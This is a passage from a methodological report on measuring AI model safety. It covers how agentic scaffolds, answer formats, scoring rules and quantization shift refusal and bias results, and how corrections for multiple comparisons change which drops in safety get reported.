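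He then ran a version of map-reduce that adds the options to every sub-question, using 100 questions from BBQ and 100 from TruthfulQA.

| Model | Safe answers out of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
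| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Restoring the options recovered most of the loss for three models, less than half for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The intervals are wide (4% to 67% for GPT-5.2). The new version also told the model to consider the options, so the recovery may not come from the options alone. A smaller comparison, with 50 BBQ questions and one model, also suggests that losing the options lowers scores. DeepSeek lost 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but only 4 with a commercial framework's version, in which every call also includes the original question. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to cause the loss. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length without splitting the question, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

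Much of the map-reduce drop may therefore reveal little about safety in ordinary use. People rarely give a chatbot a list of lettered options, so a scaffold that loses those options does little harm outside a benchmark. But an operator whose system handles multiple-choice questions would see the full drop, whatever its cause.

Lost answer options can't explain why Llama 4 refused fewer harmful prompts, because the XSTest and OR-Bench prompts have none. A harmful request might look harmless once a model has split it into parts, but the study didn't isolate this effect. An evaluator testing a scaffold should read the input to each model call to find out whether the scaffold changes the model's behaviour or just garbles the test prompts.

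### Answer format and scoring

To measure how much the format alone matters, Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions with and without answer options.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Factual knowledge about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
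| MMLU, general knowledge (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the safety benchmarks, models scored about 5 to 20 points higher on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. By testing its original model with open-ended questions and its variant with multiple-choice ones, the company could have found a 5-point rise in bias even if the models were identical.

The two formats also differ in scoring, since software reads the chosen letter in multiple-choice answers and a judge model scores open-ended ones. A lenient judge could produce some of the difference. The MMLU result makes a generally lenient judge less likely, because open-ended scores were lower there, but each benchmark had its own scoring instructions, so the judge could be lenient on some and strict on others. The control on factual knowledge about AI hardly helps to rule this out, since it had only ten questions and its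 interval runs from −16 to +15 points.

Even the rule for extracting the answer letter from a response can change a model's score. Llama 4 often discusses several options before it answers. In one experiment, reading the last letter in each response instead of the first raised its accuracy on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0%. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a 2026 forum post in which Gringras described an earlier version of the study, gave the difference between formats on BBQ as 16.2 points. In the revised study the difference is 4.8 points, because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3% while the open-ended score stayed at 99.2%.

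Some responses contain no readable answer, and Gringras counts them as unsafe in his main analysis. Under map-reduce, they made up 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice responses. Opus's drop on those benchmarks is 14.7 points if they count as unsafe and 10.7 if he excludes them. With Gemini and ReAct, excluding them changes a 1.6-point drop to a 0.6-point gain. Counting unreadable answers as failures makes sense for an operator whose users would receive them, but it is a poor measure of whether the model itself has become less safe.

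An earlier version of the study identified refusals by searching responses for keywords instead of using a judge. Gringras compared the two methods on five findings and found that keyword matching had created, reversed or exaggerated four of them. For example, an apparent 14-point fall for DeepSeek on borderline requests became a 4-point rise when a judge scored the responses.

### The quantization matrix

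Developers often check a compressed model's general quality first and test its safety only if something looks wrong. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether this shortcut works, using results from six small open models. The data has 51 rows, each for one model in one format. Six rows are baselines. Another 34 use GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, at 2 to 8 bits. The other 11 use the 4-bit methods AWQ and GPTQ.

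In nine rows, refusals fell by at least 10 points while quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved. Kadadekar calls these "hidden-danger" rows because a team that checked only quality would probably approve the models. Quality here means BERTScore, which compares a model's text with a reference text.

| Model and format | Change in quality | Drop in refusals | Net refusals lost, out of 220 |
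|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | 68.2 points | 150 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | 61.8 | 136 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | 55.5 | 122 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | 22.7 | 50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | 20.9 | 46 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.5 | 15.9 | 35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | 13.6 | 30 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | 12.3 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | 12.3 | 27 |

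Kadadekar doesn't directly state how many prompts the refusal rates cover. Every drop in his list is a whole multiple of 1/220, however, so the number is probably 220 out of the 468 safety prompts each model received. (One of his tables mentions 100 prompts per row, but with 100 prompts every drop would be a whole number of points.)

An average over all quantized models would hide large differences between them. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ rows were hidden-danger rows, but none of the 16 GGUF rows at 5 bits or more was. In those GGUF rows, the refusal rate measured by the judge changed by less than 3 percentage points.

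#### Whether the smallest drops are noise

The smallest drop in the table is a net loss of 27 refusals. The published rates don't show how many results changed in each direction, but this hardly matters for a single comparison. McNemar's exact test would give a p value below 0.05 unless more than about 175 of the 220 results had changed, and even two models that each refused at random half the time would disagree on only about 110.

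Kadadekar made 45 such comparisons, though, and singled out rows with large drops. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5% threshold by 45, which gives 0.0011. The smallest of these drops would still pass if no more than about 60 of the 220 results had changed. Abbas and colleagues, who also tested small models, found that quantization changed up to 18% of results. At that rate, at most about 40 of the 220 results would have changed, so even the smallest drops are probably real.

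The size of these drops is less certain. If 18% of the results changed, the interval for a 12.3-point drop would run from about 7 to 18 points, so the true drop may be below the 10-point cut-off. Selecting rows for their large observed drops also tends to overstate the true drops. The claim that quality was stable is uncertain too, because Kadadekar used a fixed band of 2 points without testing each row for equivalence.

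#### Whether the drops are real refusals lost

Scoring is a bigger concern. The drops in the table appear to come from matching standard refusal phrases, since scores from the judge, Gemma 3 12B, changed less. The largest change in the judge's scores was 51 points for GPTQ models, compared with 68 in the table, and 8 points for 3-bit GGUF models, compared with 14. The 3-bit Llama model would therefore not have met the 10-point cut-off by the judge's scores.

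Kadadekar also found that models with larger losses gave longer refusals with more varied openings. Phrase matching may have missed some of these refusals, as Abbas and colleagues warned. But the judge still found drops of more than 50 points, which wording is unlikely to explain.

A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 labels, and Kadadekar reports that the second judge's labels didn't remove any row from the hidden-danger group. No human checked the labels, so both judges may have made the same mistakes. The AWQ and GPTQ models also ran in different software from the GGUF models, so any comparison with a GGUF baseline changed both the software and the quantization method.

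#### How far the result extends

Kadadekar's first finding is weaker than it sounds. He correlated each measure of quality with each measure of safety within each model, and the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others for all 36 pairs of measures. But if quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would show the same sign only about 3% of the time, so about 35 of the 36 pairs would have mixed signs by chance. The result is good evidence against a strong link that holds in every model, but it doesn't show that the link reverses between models. The nine hidden-danger rows are much better evidence against the shortcut.

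Kadadekar cites four earlier studies in which compression changed safety-related behaviour while general usefulness held up, including Kharinaev and colleagues' *Investigating the impact of quantization methods on the safety and reliability of large language models* (2025). He says the Kharinaev study covered only safety or only particular methods, whereas he measures both quality and safety on the same models across three families of methods. He and Kharinaev's group agree that a team can't skip the safety test just because quality looks fine.

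None of the six models has more than about seven billion parameters, and Kadadekar doesn't claim that his findings apply to larger ones. All the prompts were in English and needed only one reply. Within those limits, following the lesson takes little testing, since a few hundred harmful requests were enough to reveal the largest drops.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Reporting results separately for each model and benchmark avoids misleading averages but makes false positives more likely. Six models, three scaffolds and four benchmarks give 72 comparisons with the direct setting. If the scaffolds had no effect, tests at the 5% level would flag 3.6 of these comparisons on average, about half as drops and half as gains. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 97.5%.

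One of the two usual ways to deal with this is Holm's method, which limits the chance of making even one false claim to 5%. It sorts the p values from smallest to largest and, with ten tests, compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 0.05/9, and so on. It stops at the first p value above its threshold, and only the results before that count as significant.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false claims among all claims to 5%, provided that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. For ten tests, its thresholds are 0.05 × 1/10, 0.05 × 2/10, and so on. The method sorts the p values from smallest to largest, finds the last one at or below its threshold, and counts that result and all earlier ones as significant.

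For the company's ten categories, McNemar's exact test gives these results:

| Category | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | p | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 9 | 0 | 0.0039 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| Self-harm | 8 | 0 | 0.0078 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| Fraud | 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| Seven others, together | 2 | 10 | 0.5 or more each | 0.0071 to 0.05 | 0.020 to 0.050 |

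Without a correction, the company would report drops in all three named categories. With Benjamini-Hochberg, it would report drops in weapons and self-harm, and with Holm, only in weapons. The self-harm data are the same in all three cases, with eight refusals lost and none gained.

Gringras uses the Holm correction for his three main comparisons and Benjamini-Hochberg for the many combinations of model and benchmark. A reader who picks a striking result out of such a study should also correct for the number of results they chose from. Llama 4's fall from 118 to 104 refusals of harmful prompts has a p value of about 0.005 if the two settings are treated as separate samples. This misses the Bonferroni threshold for 18 combinations of model and scaffold, which is 0.05/18, or 0.0028. McNemar's exact test, which uses paired results, would meet the threshold if no more than 20 of the 125 results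 had changed between settings, but the totals don't show how many did.

The choice of statistical method can also determine whether a test finds a difference between models. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a software package for comparing evaluations, reanalysed the MMLU accuracy of nine models, making 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, although the published accuracies give uncorrected p values of about 0.02 to 0.03 for those gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction would have left all three significant, because all 36 uncorrected p values are below 0.05. Chandrahas had only total scores and therefore used a test for separate samples. A paired test might have given smaller p values.

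#### When a missed drop is the worse error

Both corrections reduce false alarms but miss more real drops in safety. Suppose one setting out of 72 has become less safe, and the test for each setting has 80% power at the usual 5% threshold. Holm's first threshold is 0.05/72, or about 0.0007, which lowers the power to about 28%. To get back to 80%, the evaluator would need about 2.3 times as many requests in every comparison.

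Benjamini-Hochberg is no better at detecting a single drop in safety, because its first threshold is the same. It detects more drops when many settings have become less safe, because each small p value relaxes the threshold for the next. It therefore suits a broad change, such as aggressive quantization, better than a scaffold that fails in one setting. However, a long list of detected drops will usually contain a few false ones.

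Missing a drop can do more harm than running a second test, so it is sensible to run the first round without a correction and then retest every flagged drop on new requests. If nothing had changed in any of the 72 settings, the first round would flag about 1.8 false drops on average, and about 0.05 would be significant again in the second round. The overall risk of a false claim is therefore about as low as with Holm's correction.

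The procedure also catches far more real drops than Holm does with the same first round. Suppose the first round has an 80% chance of detecting a drop. A second round with about 1.7 times as many requests has a 95% chance of detecting it, so the chance that both rounds flag the drop is 76%. Only the settings flagged in the first round need the extra requests. In the company's example, the company would test fraud again instead of leaving it out of the report. It should still report how many comparisons it made, and it should not treat a setting as proven safe because the first round didn't flag it.

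The company doesn't need to correct for multiple tests if it will deploy the variant only when every category passes a non-inferiority test. A variant with too large a drop in any category has at most a 5% chance of being deployed, however many other tests the company runs, because it must pass that category's test. But this rule can also block safe variants. If a variant is exactly as safe as the original and has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten independent categories, it has only an 11% chance of passing in all of them. Raising that to 80% takes about 2.2 times as many requests in each category.
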